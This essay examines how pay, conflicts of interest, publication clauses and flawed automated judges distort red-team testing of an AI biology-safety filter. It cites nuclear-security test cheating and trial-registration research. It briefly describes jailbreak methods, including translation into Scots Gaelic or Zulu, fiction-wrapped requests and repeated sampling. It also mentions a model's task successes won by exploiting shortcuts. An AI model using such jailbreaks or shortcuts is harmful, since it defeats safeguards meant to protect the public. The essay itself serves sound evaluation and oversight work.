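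Guards had also interfered with the scoring. Participants wore sensors that registered simulated gunshots, and a guard whose sensor didn't work couldn't be counted as killed. Some participants reportedly removed the batteries or covered the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline.

The investigators found this testimony credible but had no documents to support it. Two employees of Wackenhut, the guard contractor at the time, denied having passed on restricted information. They said that training concentrated on the site's weakest points, which the tests also targeted, so a guard could mistake ordinary preparation for a leak. The investigation also doesn't show that money caused the cheating, since pride and fear of criticism might have been enough. Wackenhut could earn an award fee based on its performance, but the investigators didn't report how much of it, if any, depended on winning mock attacks.

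The problem continued after that report. In August 2012, a month after a security breach at Y-12, an inspector found what he took to be a copy of a security knowledge test in the patrol vehicle of the guard official escorting him, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials*.

Engineers who learn a red team's attacks before a test can train a filter to block those exact prompts. The filter will then pass the test without becoming much better at blocking other attacks. The engineers may not think of this as cheating, since fixing known weaknesses is their job. Balesni and colleagues suggest limiting what the blue team knows about successful attacks, so that it has to build safeguards that also work against new ones.

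The Y-12 case also suggests an easy check. The manager noticed the problem because he had a prediction to compare with the result. A red team could record how often it expects each type of attack to succeed before testing starts. A filter that does far better than expected may be excellent, but the developer should find out why before treating the result as a success.

### One firm on both sides

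Wackenhut also helped plan the mock attacks at Y-12, and the inspector general asked the Energy Department to consider whether one contractor should do both jobs. The same question arose on a larger scale at commercial nuclear power plants, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates. *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), from the NRC Office of the Inspector General, describes that case.

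Before September 2001, the mock attackers at a plant were police officers or guards from that plant or others. Later pilot exercises showed that these attackers didn't always fight as well as a trained enemy would. The NRC wanted a better team, but industry representatives worried that a single permanent team would become more skilled than the attackers that plants had to be able to resist. Their objection is fair if the test is supposed to represent a particular kind of attacker, but it would also suit any plant that wanted an easier test.

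In December 2003, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let the nuclear industry choose and train the mock attackers. The industry's lobbying group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, hired Wackenhut, which guarded about half of the country's nuclear power plants. The Project On Government Oversight called this a blatant conflict of interest. The NRC replied that it had told its staff to make sure Wackenhut's attackers and guards were clearly separated.

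The inspector general found in 2006 that Wackenhut and the institute had taken reasonable steps to keep the two groups apart, and that NRC inspectors seemed able to detect irregularities in the exercises. But nobody could guarantee that the groups didn't exchange plans. The steps were also voluntary, so the NRC couldn't enforce them. The NRC had also given the institute a six-month schedule of exercises, which the institute didn't need and forwarded to Wackenhut.

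This investigation found that cheating was possible but found no proof that anyone had cheated. A mock attacker employed by Wackenhut had little reason to embarrass a Wackenhut guard team, however the company was organized. An AI developer's red team and filter engineers also work for one company, so separate managers and restricted files will only partly address this conflict of interest. The developer can at least have somebody outside both teams choose the attacks for the final test and keep them secret until it begins.

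### Paying for an absence of bad news

Balesni and colleagues also propose ways to pay the blue team. Part of its pay could increase the fewer rounds of attack it takes for the red team to run out of successful ideas. That would encourage engineers to build robust safeguards early, but it would also reward them for getting an attack ruled unfair or making the red team give up. Under another proposal, their bonuses would depend on the number and severity of incidents in real use over several years. This would discourage them from building a filter that merely passes the test, but it depends on somebody reporting the incidents.

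Employers have tried similar bonuses to reduce workplace injuries. A crew that earns a bonus for every month without a reported injury has a reason to work carefully, but also a reason to hide a sprained wrist. If the whole crew shares the bonus, colleagues may discourage an injured worker from reporting because they would lose money too. A fall in reported injuries therefore doesn't by itself show that the workplace became safer.

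The argument that such bonuses suppress reports is stronger than the evidence for it. When the US Government Accountability Office reviewed the research in 2012, it found only two studies of how safety incentives affected reporting, and neither found a relationship. But several experts told the office that bonuses based on injury rates could discourage reports. Unreported injuries, like unreported jailbreaks, are hard to study because they are missing from the records.

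American aviation, by contrast, protects people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others through its Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days can normally avoid a fine or license suspension, even if the regulator later learns of the violation another way. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

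These limits matter because full immunity would let a careless pilot avoid penalties by filing a form after every flight. The arrangement also doesn't pay for reports, so nobody gains by inventing one. It works best for people who have something to lose by staying silent. A developer could offer similar protection to an engineer who reports a hole in their own part of the filter before the red team finds it. The hole wouldn't count against the engineer's bonus unless they had created it deliberately or ignored an earlier warning about it.

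### A bonus plan for the six weeks

Suppose the developer cancels the launch bonus for its red team and pays each member as follows. The amounts are invented.

| Part of the bonus | Amount | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | $5,000 | A reviewer who can't see the model's replies agrees that the red teamer followed the plan and pursued promising leads |
| Documentation | $3,000 | A colleague can repeat 20 randomly chosen attempts using only the notes |
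| Confirmed findings | $2,000 each, for up to three | Somebody else confirms the hole within a year |

A careful search that finds nothing earns $8,000, and one with three confirmed findings earns $14,000. Because most of the money doesn't depend on finding holes, the red teamer can spend time on unfamiliar attacks and record the ones that fail. A bonus for findings alone would discourage both.

The effort payment is the easiest to game. A red teamer could propose an easy plan and carry it out perfectly, or use an AI model to fill the log with thousands of attempts in an afternoon. The reviewer should approve the plan before work starts and judge the reasons for the attempts as well as their number. A red teamer who writes well may still get credit for a mediocre search.

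The documentation payment could encourage people to record only attempts that a colleague could easily repeat. To prevent this, the developer should draw the sample from the server's records and look for each attempt in the notes. If somebody has left out 10 percent of their attempts, a random sample of 20 has an 88 percent chance of including at least one missing attempt. The colleague needs to be able to send the same attack but doesn't need to get the same reply, since models often answer the same prompt differently. Checking 20 attempts at 15 minutes each takes five hours per red teamer.

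If the developer allows a year for confirmation, it can also pay for suspicions. For example, a red teamer might report that the filter seems weak against questions split across several conversations, without managing to produce a dangerous answer. If a bounty hunter produces one that way four months later, the red teamer earns $2,000. This encourages people to report ambiguous results they might otherwise leave out, but also to list every weakness they can imagine and wait for one to be confirmed. To limit this, the developer could accept at most ten suspicions per person and require each suspicion to name a specific attack and the result it would produce.

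The limit of three paid findings also gives a red teamer who finds a fourth hole a reason to save it for the next test. Removing the limit would solve that but would make findings a larger part of the bonus. A compromise is to pay $500 for each finding after the third. An engineer could also collude with a friend on the red team by leaving a hole in the filter, telling the friend where it is and splitting the $2,000. Freezing the filter before announcing the bonus would prevent this in the first test but not in later ones, because the engineers will then expect a bonus.

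The plan also doesn't remove the earlier conflict over shares. For the red teamer with $400,000 of stock, $2,000 still wouldn't cover the $2,600 average cost of reporting a hole. The developer would have to pay more for serious findings, staff the team with people who own little stock, or rely on red teamers to report holes anyway. Many people would, but a plan that depends on this should at least not penalize them for reporting.

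The filter's engineers need their own pay plan, and they shouldn't earn more when the red team finds less. The developer could instead pay them for how well the repaired filter blocks attacks they haven't seen. If the red team finds 30 working attacks, the developer could give the engineers 20 to learn from and keep 10 for a retest. After the retest, the engineers should get the other 10 as well, because the developer would otherwise launch with holes it knew about but had told nobody to fix. The repairs and retest take time, so the red team would have to hand over its first findings by about the fourth week.

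## Deciding what must be disclosed, and to whom

Good payment terms reassure only the people who know about them. Suppose the developer with the biology filter cancels its launch bonus, pays its outside firm on delivery, then publishes one sentence saying that experts found no way through. Readers can't tell that test from one with the opposite incentives. They need to know where the evaluators looked, what they recorded, what was removed, and who graded the findings.

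### What a reader needs to know

| The report should state | What this helps a reader detect |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested, what they left out, and who decided | A search steered away from weak areas |
| The exact instructions | Wording that raised or lowered the success rate, as in the instruction study |
| Hours, attempts and computing budget for each area | A null result with little work behind it |
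| The version tested, the access granted and any requests refused | A test of a different system, or one that evaluators couldn't examine properly |
| Payment terms, including when each part falls due | Which result paid best, and so which kind of distortion to look for |
| Shares, other contracts and expected future work | The same, for rewards outside the fee |
| Every finding and every null result | Selective recording |
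| Who graded severity, on what scale, and any grades changed later | Exaggerated or softened findings |
| What somebody removed, who removed it and why | Withholding |

A general statement about conflicts of interest can't replace disclosure of the payment terms. "The developer paid for this test" is true both of a firm that gets $60,000 on delivery and of one that loses $20,000 of it if the developer rejects the report. Heart research shows how little readers can learn from such statements. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the trials published from 2000 on, 28 percent had no disclosure section. In all the others, at least one author had a consulting relationship with industry, so that fact alone couldn't help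 a reader decide which of those trials to trust.

The computing budget matters because evaluators with a small one can miss a weakness. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes cyberattack tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the highest budget. Finding no weakness with 10 million tokens would therefore be little evidence that an attacker with 100 million would find none.

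Grading decisions can matter just as much. The playbook also describes METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The first estimate was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 when METR excluded successes the model achieved by exploiting shortcuts. METR was testing ability rather than a filter, but readers of a red-team report that gives only a final count would not see similar decisions.

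### What OpenAI's publication clauses allow

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. Assessors may use their work in noncommercial research and academic publications, but they need OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. They also need advance written permission to disclose confidential information, which includes their own work product and the terms of the contract. An assessor therefore needs permission to reveal what it found or how OpenAI paid for the work.

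The clauses are stricter about unreleased models. If a model isn't public on the proposed publication date, its outputs and anything the assessor discovered by using it are confidential. This applies to individual versions and snapshots. Suppose a developer with these terms learns of a hole in its filter in week three, repairs it, and launches the repaired version in week six. Read literally, the clause keeps the hole confidential even after the launch, because the version that contained it never became public. Readers might see a clean retest without learning about the hole, which would have given them reason to suspect others.

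Some of the excerpts contain exceptions. One excerpt lets researchers publish noncommercial work based on a publicly released version without approval, and ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets. It also permits disclosures required by law, though the researcher must try to limit them. The excerpts use different names for the parties and probably come from more than one kind of agreement, so some assessors may not have these exceptions. Two years is also a long time to wait for information about a model that the developer may replace within months.

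OpenAI's stated reasons for these reviews are confidentiality, accuracy and the protection of its intellectual property. It doesn't mention the danger of publishing harmful details, although that would be the strongest argument for keeping a working jailbreak private. The company lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that were published after such a review. OpenAI therefore does approve some reports, but readers can't tell from them what it refused, or what assessors left out because they expected a refusal.

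None of these reasons requires a general veto. If an evaluator has made a mistake, the sponsor can point it out before publication and publish a reply if the two still disagree. The sponsor can protect trade secrets and dangerous details by deleting specific passages. OpenAI's excerpts set no deadline for approval and don't limit the grounds for refusing it, so a sponsor that copied them could hold a harsh report until after launch without giving a reason.

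Deleting one finding can mislead readers more than blocking the whole report. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 filters are seriously flawed, and evaluators find and report 24 of the flaws. If sponsors delete the finding from 12 of those reports and publish the rest of each one, readers see 88 clean reports, of which 18, or 20 percent, describe flawed filters. Blocking the 12 reports instead would leave 76 clean reports, of which 6, or 8 percent, describe flawed filters. Readers could also ask about the missing reports if they knew the tests had taken place.

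The developer could instead give itself 14 days to comment, limit deletions to categories named in the contract, and let the evaluator mark every deletion with its category. METR's agreement with Anthropic has similar limits on redactions. Marking deletions does the developer little harm if its reasons are good, but attackers can learn from the marks that there is something to find.

### Whether committing in advance changes what people report

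Medical researchers have long had trouble with missing results. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98 percent of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with 48 percent of negative ones. If half of 100 trials were positive, doctors would see 49 positive and 24 negative ones, and would think the drugs worked about two-thirds of the time.

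Researchers can also mislead readers by choosing which outcome to emphasize after seeing the data. If a useless drug is tested on ten unrelated outcomes, with a 2.5 percent chance of seeming to help on each, the chance that it seems to help on at least one is 22 percent (1 − 0.975^10). Trial registration is meant to prevent this by making researchers declare their main outcome publicly in advance.

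Kaplan and Irvin compared large heart trials from before and after registration became standard. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Only 2 of the 25 later trials did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing the results, and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been free to call that the main outcome, the success rate might have stayed close to 57 percent.

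Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that the comparison can't prove registration caused the change. The registered trials were all more recent than the unregistered ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. For example, ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit. The funding institute had also become more directly involved in running trials. A switch to tougher comparisons is a less likely explanation, because about 60 percent of the trials in each period used a placebo.

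Psychology journals have tried a stronger commitment called a registered report. The journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and, if it accepts the plan, promises to publish the results whatever they are. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 comparison by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, in which 44 percent of registered reports and 96 percent of ordinary papers had positive results.

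Some of that gap probably reflects which studies people choose to register. Scheel's *Positive result rates in psychology* gives figures from an earlier version of the comparison, in which 42 of the 68 registered reports repeated earlier research and none of the 142 ordinary papers did. Researchers may choose to repeat studies they already doubt. Of the 26 registered reports on original questions, 54 percent had positive results, still far below the rate for ordinary papers. But people who expect a null result gain the most from guaranteed publication, so the format alone may not explain even this smaller gap.

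*Registered reports* makes a related comparison across 60 parapsychology papers on extrasensory perception and moving objects by thought. Most scientists think neither power exists. If they are right, about 5 percent of statistical tests should be significant by chance. In the ordinary papers, 28.4 percent were significant, compared with 8.4 percent in the registered reports, which is statistically compatible with chance. The researchers who registered their plans may also have been more careful in other ways, but the higher rate in the ordinary papers is hard to explain without some selective reporting.

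Filing a plan without a promise of publication seems to do much less. Van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 psychology studies that had filed a plan with 193 similar studies that hadn't, excluding registered reports. The shares of positive results were 69 and 68 percent, though the researchers identified results differently in the two groups, which may have hidden a difference. Economics provides similar evidence. Brodeur and Cook, in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, analyzed 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials. Registration alone made no meaningful difference to signs that researchers had adjusted their analyses to get significant results, but trials with a complete analysis plan showed fewer of those signs. According to the study's published version, many registrations aren't detailed enough to constrain what researchers do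 after they see the data.

These studies suggest that a red-team sponsor should commit to publishing the results and to a detailed plan, since a vague one may change nothing. They don't show how large the effect would be in AI testing. Scientists usually want a positive result, while a developer about to launch may want a null one. The same commitment should limit selection in either direction, because it fixes the choices before anyone knows which will produce the preferred result.

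Somebody also has to enforce registration. *Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that the registered share of published trials rose from 25 percent in 2005 to only 52 percent in 2015, even though many major journals had begun to require registration. AI developers can publish reports on their own websites without a journal's approval, so pressure to register would have to come from a regulator or from customers who refuse to give credit for unregistered tests.

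### A registered plan for the biology filter

Before the first attack, the developer and its evaluators could file a dated plan with an organization independent of both. The plan would contain:

- the versions of the model and filter, and the claim that the test is meant to support
- the areas to search, who chose them, and the instructions
- the budget, such as 480 hours of specialist work and at least 300 logged attempts in each of four areas
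- the rule for counting a success, and who applies it
- the payment terms and the evaluators' other stakes
- the publication date, the permitted grounds for deletions, and who decides on them

The rule for counting successes needs an exact cutoff. Suppose a judge scores 400 replies for harm on a ten-point scale, and 20 replies score six or more but only 4 score eight or more. The developer could truthfully report an attack success rate of either 5 percent or 1 percent. If it chooses the cutoff after seeing the scores, readers should expect the lower figure.

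A rigid plan would be bad for red-teaming, though, because good attackers follow up on surprises. The plan could reserve a third of the hours for attacks nobody has thought of yet. The evaluators would report these findings but leave them out of the success rate for planned attacks. They should also keep the original plan, and date and explain any change to it.

Evaluators who refine their attacks as they test can use advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes. Its *Best Practice* advises evaluators to adjust their methods on one set of test items and report results from another. It suggests, as a starting point, saving 20 to 30 percent of items for the final measurement. A red team with 100 forbidden questions could refine its jailbreaks on 70 and then try the finished versions on the other 30. Otherwise, a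 jailbreak might look universal only because the evaluators had tailored it to the questions they measured it on.

The Network also calls it best practice to file a plan in advance, and its version of the process includes approving a draft of the results report before evaluators start work with the model. The developer and the evaluators could agree on the whole report at that stage, with blanks for the numbers. This would include the wording to use if the filter fails, which is presumably easier to agree on before that happens.

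Publishing the full plan in advance would let the filter's engineers prepare for its attacks, much as the guards at Y-12 benefited from seeing the simulations. The organization holding the plan could instead keep it sealed and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document. Changing even one word of the plan would produce a different code, so when the organization releases the plan after the test, readers could check that it hasn't been altered.

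The register should also list every test that a developer commissions, because otherwise the developer could hire several firms and publish only the mildest report. If three firms each have an independent 50 percent chance of finding a serious hole, the chance that at least one finds nothing is 87.5 percent. The developer could then publish that firm's report, and readers would not know about the other two.

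### What current guidance asks for

Several organizations published advice on reporting AI evaluations in 2026. OpenAI released its playbook in May. Canada's industry department (ISED) published *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which came from the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The Network completed its document around the time of a meeting in Seoul and says the document is for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes these evaluators as crucial to trusted use of AI.

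| Guidance | Main requests | Payment terms? | Null results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's playbook | The claim, tasks, system, budget, attack methods and checks for misleading results | No | No specific request |
| ISED | Purpose, methods, settings, uncertainty, limits and conflicts of interest | Only the evaluator's relationship and interests | No specific request |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | A documented method, full logs and a record of discarded settings | No | Partly, through logs and discarded settings |
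| EU code of practice, Appendix 3 | Valid, reproducible evaluations, according to the Network | Not part of these standards | Not part of these standards |

OpenAI's playbook is the most useful of these for judging a test of safeguards. OpenAI asks evaluators to describe the attacker they have in mind and test the strongest credible attack within a stated budget. In one example, the UK institute's experts used a coding tool to build software that reapplied a jailbreak whenever the model blocked them. A test with simple prompts would have supported only the narrower claim that the safeguards resist such prompts. OpenAI also recommends considering the expected cost of a successful attack. If an attack works once in 200 attempts and each attempt costs 50 cents, a success costs $100 on average, which most attackers could afford.

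But a report could satisfy the playbook without mentioning that the evaluator would lose money by reporting a vulnerability. OpenAI also makes its requests subject to security and confidentiality concerns, and its sample clauses treat contract terms as confidential. An evaluator following both documents would need permission to publish its payment terms.

The Canadian list comes closest to covering payment. It includes evaluators' relationship with the developer or deployer among the things to disclose, so that readers can consider possible bias and decide whether to seek further testing. An evaluator could comply by naming the developer as a client, without disclosing any payment due on acceptance or any talks about another contract.

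The Network asks for the best records of unsuccessful work, but its document explicitly excludes red-teaming. It also asks evaluators to keep full logs, which isn't the same as publishing them. The Network notes that the European code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means that a test should measure what it is supposed to measure, its results should apply outside the test conditions, and it should give similar results when repeated. A report that left out failed attempts would have trouble meeting the reproducibility standard, even without a separate rule on null results.

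A developer can fill most of the gap by also requiring the report to quote the payment clauses and to list every area searched, with the number of attempts and successes in each, including areas with no successes. If a testing firm objects to publishing its prices, the report could leave out the total but still state whether any payment depends on acceptance, timing or the result.

### Who should see which parts

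Publishing everything would help attackers. ISED warns that a fully published jailbreak test could serve as step-by-step instructions for misusing the model. Repairing the filter doesn't fully remove this risk, because the same jailbreak may work on another company's model or on an older version that people still use.

ISED therefore distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as government institutes may get more sensitive material under controls, and the developer may need the full findings in order to make repairs. For the biology filter, the division might look like this:

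| Audience | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Public | Scope, effort, payment terms, results by broad area, and a list of deletions with reasons |
| Regulator or government institute | The full report and contract, with logs and working attacks under secure conditions |
| Developer | Every finding in enough detail to reproduce and repair it |

The danger to the public comes from disclosing particular prompts, methods and biological details. That danger is no reason for a sponsor to hide payment terms, hours worked, who approved a deletion or whether a firm expected another contract, because none of these would help an attacker.

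Null results are harder to classify. If the public report lists 300 attempts using coded language and none using questions split across several conversations, attackers can see which method was not tested. The developer could report broad areas publicly and give the regulator the detailed list, or delay publishing the detailed list until somebody has tested the missing method. Either choice makes the public report less informative, and a sponsor could describe the areas so broadly that nobody would notice a gap.

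The regulator or institute can guard against this by comparing the public report with the full one to check whether the deleted details were dangerous or merely embarrassing. If it disagrees with the deletions, it could publish a short statement saying so. It would need biology experts, secure storage and permission to publish. A contract that let it read the full report but gave the developer a veto over its statement would still let the developer hide embarrassing findings. The regulator or institute may also want to stay on good terms with the developer, especially if it depends on voluntary access.

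Some test material should also be kept from the developer for a while. ISED recommends leaving part of a test set unpublished, because later models may train on published questions and then do well without being safer or more capable. It suggests that impartial outsiders keep the hidden portion. For a biology filter, they could use it to check whether a repair works on unfamiliar questions. But they would still need to tell the developer before launch about any serious hole they found.

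### Flaws that affect more than one developer

Software researchers have an established routine for reporting vulnerabilities, called coordinated disclosure. They tell whoever can fix the flaw, allow time for a repair, and then publish. AI researchers had no comparable routine as of October 2024. At a workshop that month, described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind, said that his procedure amounted to writing a paper and posting it online. He added that it isn't clear whom to tell when a flaw affects a model that other companies build into their products.

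Bounty terms can make this worse. Suppose a hunter finds a jailbreak that works on models from three developers, and one of them pays $35,000 under a nondisclosure agreement. If the agreement covers the method, the hunter could lose the reward and future invitations by warning the other two. The developer that paid can fix its filter while its competitors remain exposed, and the competitors' users have no way to find out.

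Contracts could make an exception for reports to other affected developers. The first developer might get a week to confirm the flaw, and then either that developer or the hunter could send the details to the others through a secure channel. This is risky because every additional recipient might leak the jailbreak, and a developer with poor security might receive a working attack on its competitors' models. A trusted body could limit the risk by testing the attack on other models itself and contacting only the companies whose models fail.

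At the workshop, Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face presented a framework for "coordinated flaw disclosures," adapted from the software routine. It includes automated verification and a process for settling disputes about what counts as a flaw. The dispute process matters more for AI than for most software, because it is harder to agree on whether a vague answer was dangerous than on whether a program leaked a password. If the developer alone decides what counts as a flaw, it can avoid disclosing a problem by not classifying it as one.

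### Protection for researchers without a contract

Outside researchers who never sign an agreement don't need the sponsor's approval to publish, so they are a valuable check on reports that the sponsor controls. But they take more personal risk, because the developer might close their accounts for breaking its terms of use, or threaten to sue.

Even a small legal risk can outweigh the reward for reporting. A researcher who sees a 2 percent chance of a $100,000 legal bill faces an expected cost of $2,000, which would cancel out a $2,000 bounty. An unpaid academic would have no bounty to offset that cost. Some would test anyway, but others would stick to subjects that the developer had invited them to study. Legal risk can therefore distort what researchers look for, just as payment does.

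A "safe harbor" is a promise not to punish research that follows agreed rules. Stanford HAI reports that speakers at the workshop wanted such protections for AI evaluators. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council pointed out that existing laws cover testing for security flaws, and argued that they should explicitly extend to problems such as discrimination and harmful outputs. Deb Raji, a researcher who has audited AI systems, said that auditors also lacked protection against retaliation. Geiger added that real examples of abandoned research would help make the case, which suggests that the harm was poorly documented. Such examples are hard to collect because people seldom publish accounts of tests they were afraid to run.

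Protecting researchers unconditionally would also protect attackers, who could claim to be researchers after getting caught. A developer could require researchers to act in good faith, report flaws promptly and privately, and produce no more dangerous output than they need to prove a flaw. It should avoid requiring its approval for publication, because that would give the sponsor a veto over independent researchers too. A fixed waiting period before publication would give the developer time to act without letting it decide whether the public hears about the flaw. Details that would remain dangerous after a repair could be withheld for longer.

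A developer can promise not to sue, but it can't waive criminal law or make that promise on behalf of another company whose software the researcher used. It can also withdraw the promise for future work. Lasting protection requires legislation, but researchers deciding whether to test a filter next month will have to rely on the developer's written terms.

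## Checking a report for the effects of its incentives

If the report on the biology filter discloses how the evaluators were paid, the developer's customers know which error to look for first. Evaluators who earn more for breaks may have counted too many, while those who benefit when the filter passes may have missed some or failed to report them.

| Check | Rough cost for the biology filter | What it can show | What it can't show |
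|---|---|---|---|
| Read the results for warning signs | A few hours | Patterns that honest testing seldom produces | Whether anyone did anything wrong |
| Grade a sample of replies again | 25 hours of expert time for 100 replies | How far off the reported success rate is | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Count the seeded flaws in the report | Perhaps a week of engineering, before the test | Roughly what share of flaws reached the report | Whether harder flaws remain |
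| Have a second team repeat the search | $60,000, the price of another test | Roughly how many flaws both teams missed | Flaws that neither team had the skill to find |

### How a harmless reply becomes a success

Experts can't read thousands of replies, so most evaluators use an automated judge to decide which attacks succeeded. Many early judges searched each reply for refusal phrases and counted the attack as a success if they found none. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a claim that translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43 percent of the time on GPT-4. Most of the answers they got were empty or incoherent.

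They then had five people rate 1,361 replies and compared the ratings with those of automated judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated the harm by 0.48 on average. Their own judge, which also scores how specific and convincing an answer is, overstated it by 0.01. They found that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable, so a model that has stopped refusing may still give answers of little use.

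Phrase matching still produces misleading results. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight kinds of attack on three small models. One attack translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Phrase matching counted 96.0 percent of these attempts as successes, but an AI judge following Souly's criteria counted 2.7 percent. The researchers read 50 of one model's replies to these attacks and found that 31 had just translated the request back into English.

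Nguyen and colleagues had no human grades to compare with the judges' scores, so the true rate is unknown. No judge was always stricter than another. An attack that hides the request in a science-fiction story had a success rate of zero according to a trained classifier and 37.3 percent according to the AI judge. An evaluator who tries several judges and reports only one can therefore raise or lower the reported rate, depending on which pays more.

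Better judges are available. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on the same human-graded replies. On the harder of two sets, the best judge marked 3.9 percent of failed attacks as successes. But about a third of the attacks that the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark marked as successes had failed.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic. It compares four automated judges' grades with more than 6,000 human grades and finds that the judges do little better than chance. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of replies. People graded only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. Evaluators who claim their judge agrees with experts 90 percent of the time should therefore say which replies the experts saw. Using several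 judges doesn't reliably prevent errors, because on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

Sometimes a request in the test set is harmless. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that one was for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers this fully hasn't failed, but an evaluator who counts the answer as a successful attack will report a higher success rate. Readers can check for this in minutes if the report includes its test requests.

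### When two success rates can't be compared

A developer may want to show that its new filter is stronger than its old one, or that one firm's attacks work better than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues show how judge error can create a difference where none exists. On average,

reported rate = c × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

where c is the share of real successes that the judge catches and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose attacks on two systems both succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80 percent of replies from each. On one system it catches 90 percent of successes and wrongly counts 30 percent of failures, so the reported rate is 60 percent. On the other, the figures are 76 and 16 percent, and the reported rate is 46 percent. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

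The number of tries matters even more. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack scored 89 percent and another 31 percent. The first score was based on the most harmful-looking of 392 replies to each request, and the second on a single reply. Chouldechova's team then sent one model a set of harmful requests 50 times each, with no jailbreak, at a setting that makes replies more random. The judge counted at least one success for 83 percent of the requests.

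Repeated tries also multiply the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies, it has a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one of 100 such replies. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 requests to a model 100 times each, again without a jailbreak. Phrase matching counted at least one success on every request, and the AI judge did so on half of them. Some of those successes may be real, and attackers can also ask 100 times, so a rate based on many tries is useful. But the report has to give the number of tries, and the result isn't comparable with a rate based on a single try.

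### Correcting the count with a random sample

A reader who can see the replies can correct the count by having experts regrade a sample of them. The experts shouldn't know the original grades, and someone other than the evaluator should draw the sample.

Suppose the report claims 120 successes in 400 attempts, or 30 percent. The experts grade 50 of the 120 successes and 50 of the 280 failures, shuffled together. They agree with 30 of the successes (60 percent) and find that 2 of the failures (4 percent) were dangerous answers. The corrected count is 72 (60 percent of 120) plus about 11 (4 percent of 280), or 83 successes, which is about 21 percent of the attempts.

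Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. With 2 dangerous answers in a sample of 50, the true number among the 280 supposed failures could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to about 35. Readers should put most of their effort into checking the results the evaluator had a reason to get wrong. These are the claimed successes if the evaluator was paid for breaks, and the claimed failures if the evaluator gained from a pass.

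Checking only the claimed successes can never raise the count. *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes this kind of correction in one comparison of attacks. The attack with the highest reported success rate, which sends many slightly altered copies of a request, dropped to last place because many of its claimed successes were false. The correction doesn't count real successes that the judge missed.

Readers who can't see the replies can sometimes use error rates that somebody measured elsewhere. Solving the earlier equation for the true rate gives

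true rate = (reported rate − f) / (c − f)

which statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen estimator, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains. If the reported rate is 30 percent, c is 90 percent and f is 20 percent, the true rate is about 14 percent. If f is really 10 percent, the true rate is 25 percent. The answer is therefore only as good as the assumption that the judge makes the same mistakes on these replies as it did on the earlier ones.

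That assumption is hard to check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured an AI judge's errors on 164 pairs of comments about scientific papers and used them to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. None of the 164 pairs had two comments written by people, so the researchers had to assume that the error rates also applied to such pairs. The formula also fails when the judge is barely better than guessing. If c is 55 percent and f is 50 percent, dividing by the difference multiplies any error in the reported rate by 20.

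Someone also has to run an attack again to check whether it works reliably, because grading the replies again can't show this. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) includes both checks. Experts audit a sample to estimate the share of false findings, and separate trials measure how often a weakness can be triggered again.

### Estimating missing findings with seeded flaws

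Grading a report can't reveal the flaws it leaves out, but readers can estimate how many real flaws are missing if the developer planted some before the test. For example, an engineer could weaken a copy of the biology filter in ten places, perhaps by letting through questions written in a certain code, and have the evaluators attack the copy.

Suppose the evaluators report 4 of the 10 seeded flaws and 12 real ones. If they also reported 40 percent of the real flaws, there are 12 divided by 0.4, or 30, real flaws in total, and 18 are missing from the report. Ten seeded flaws are too few for a precise estimate. Evaluators who report 4 out of 10 might have a long-run reporting rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent, which would imply between 16 and nearly 100 real flaws.

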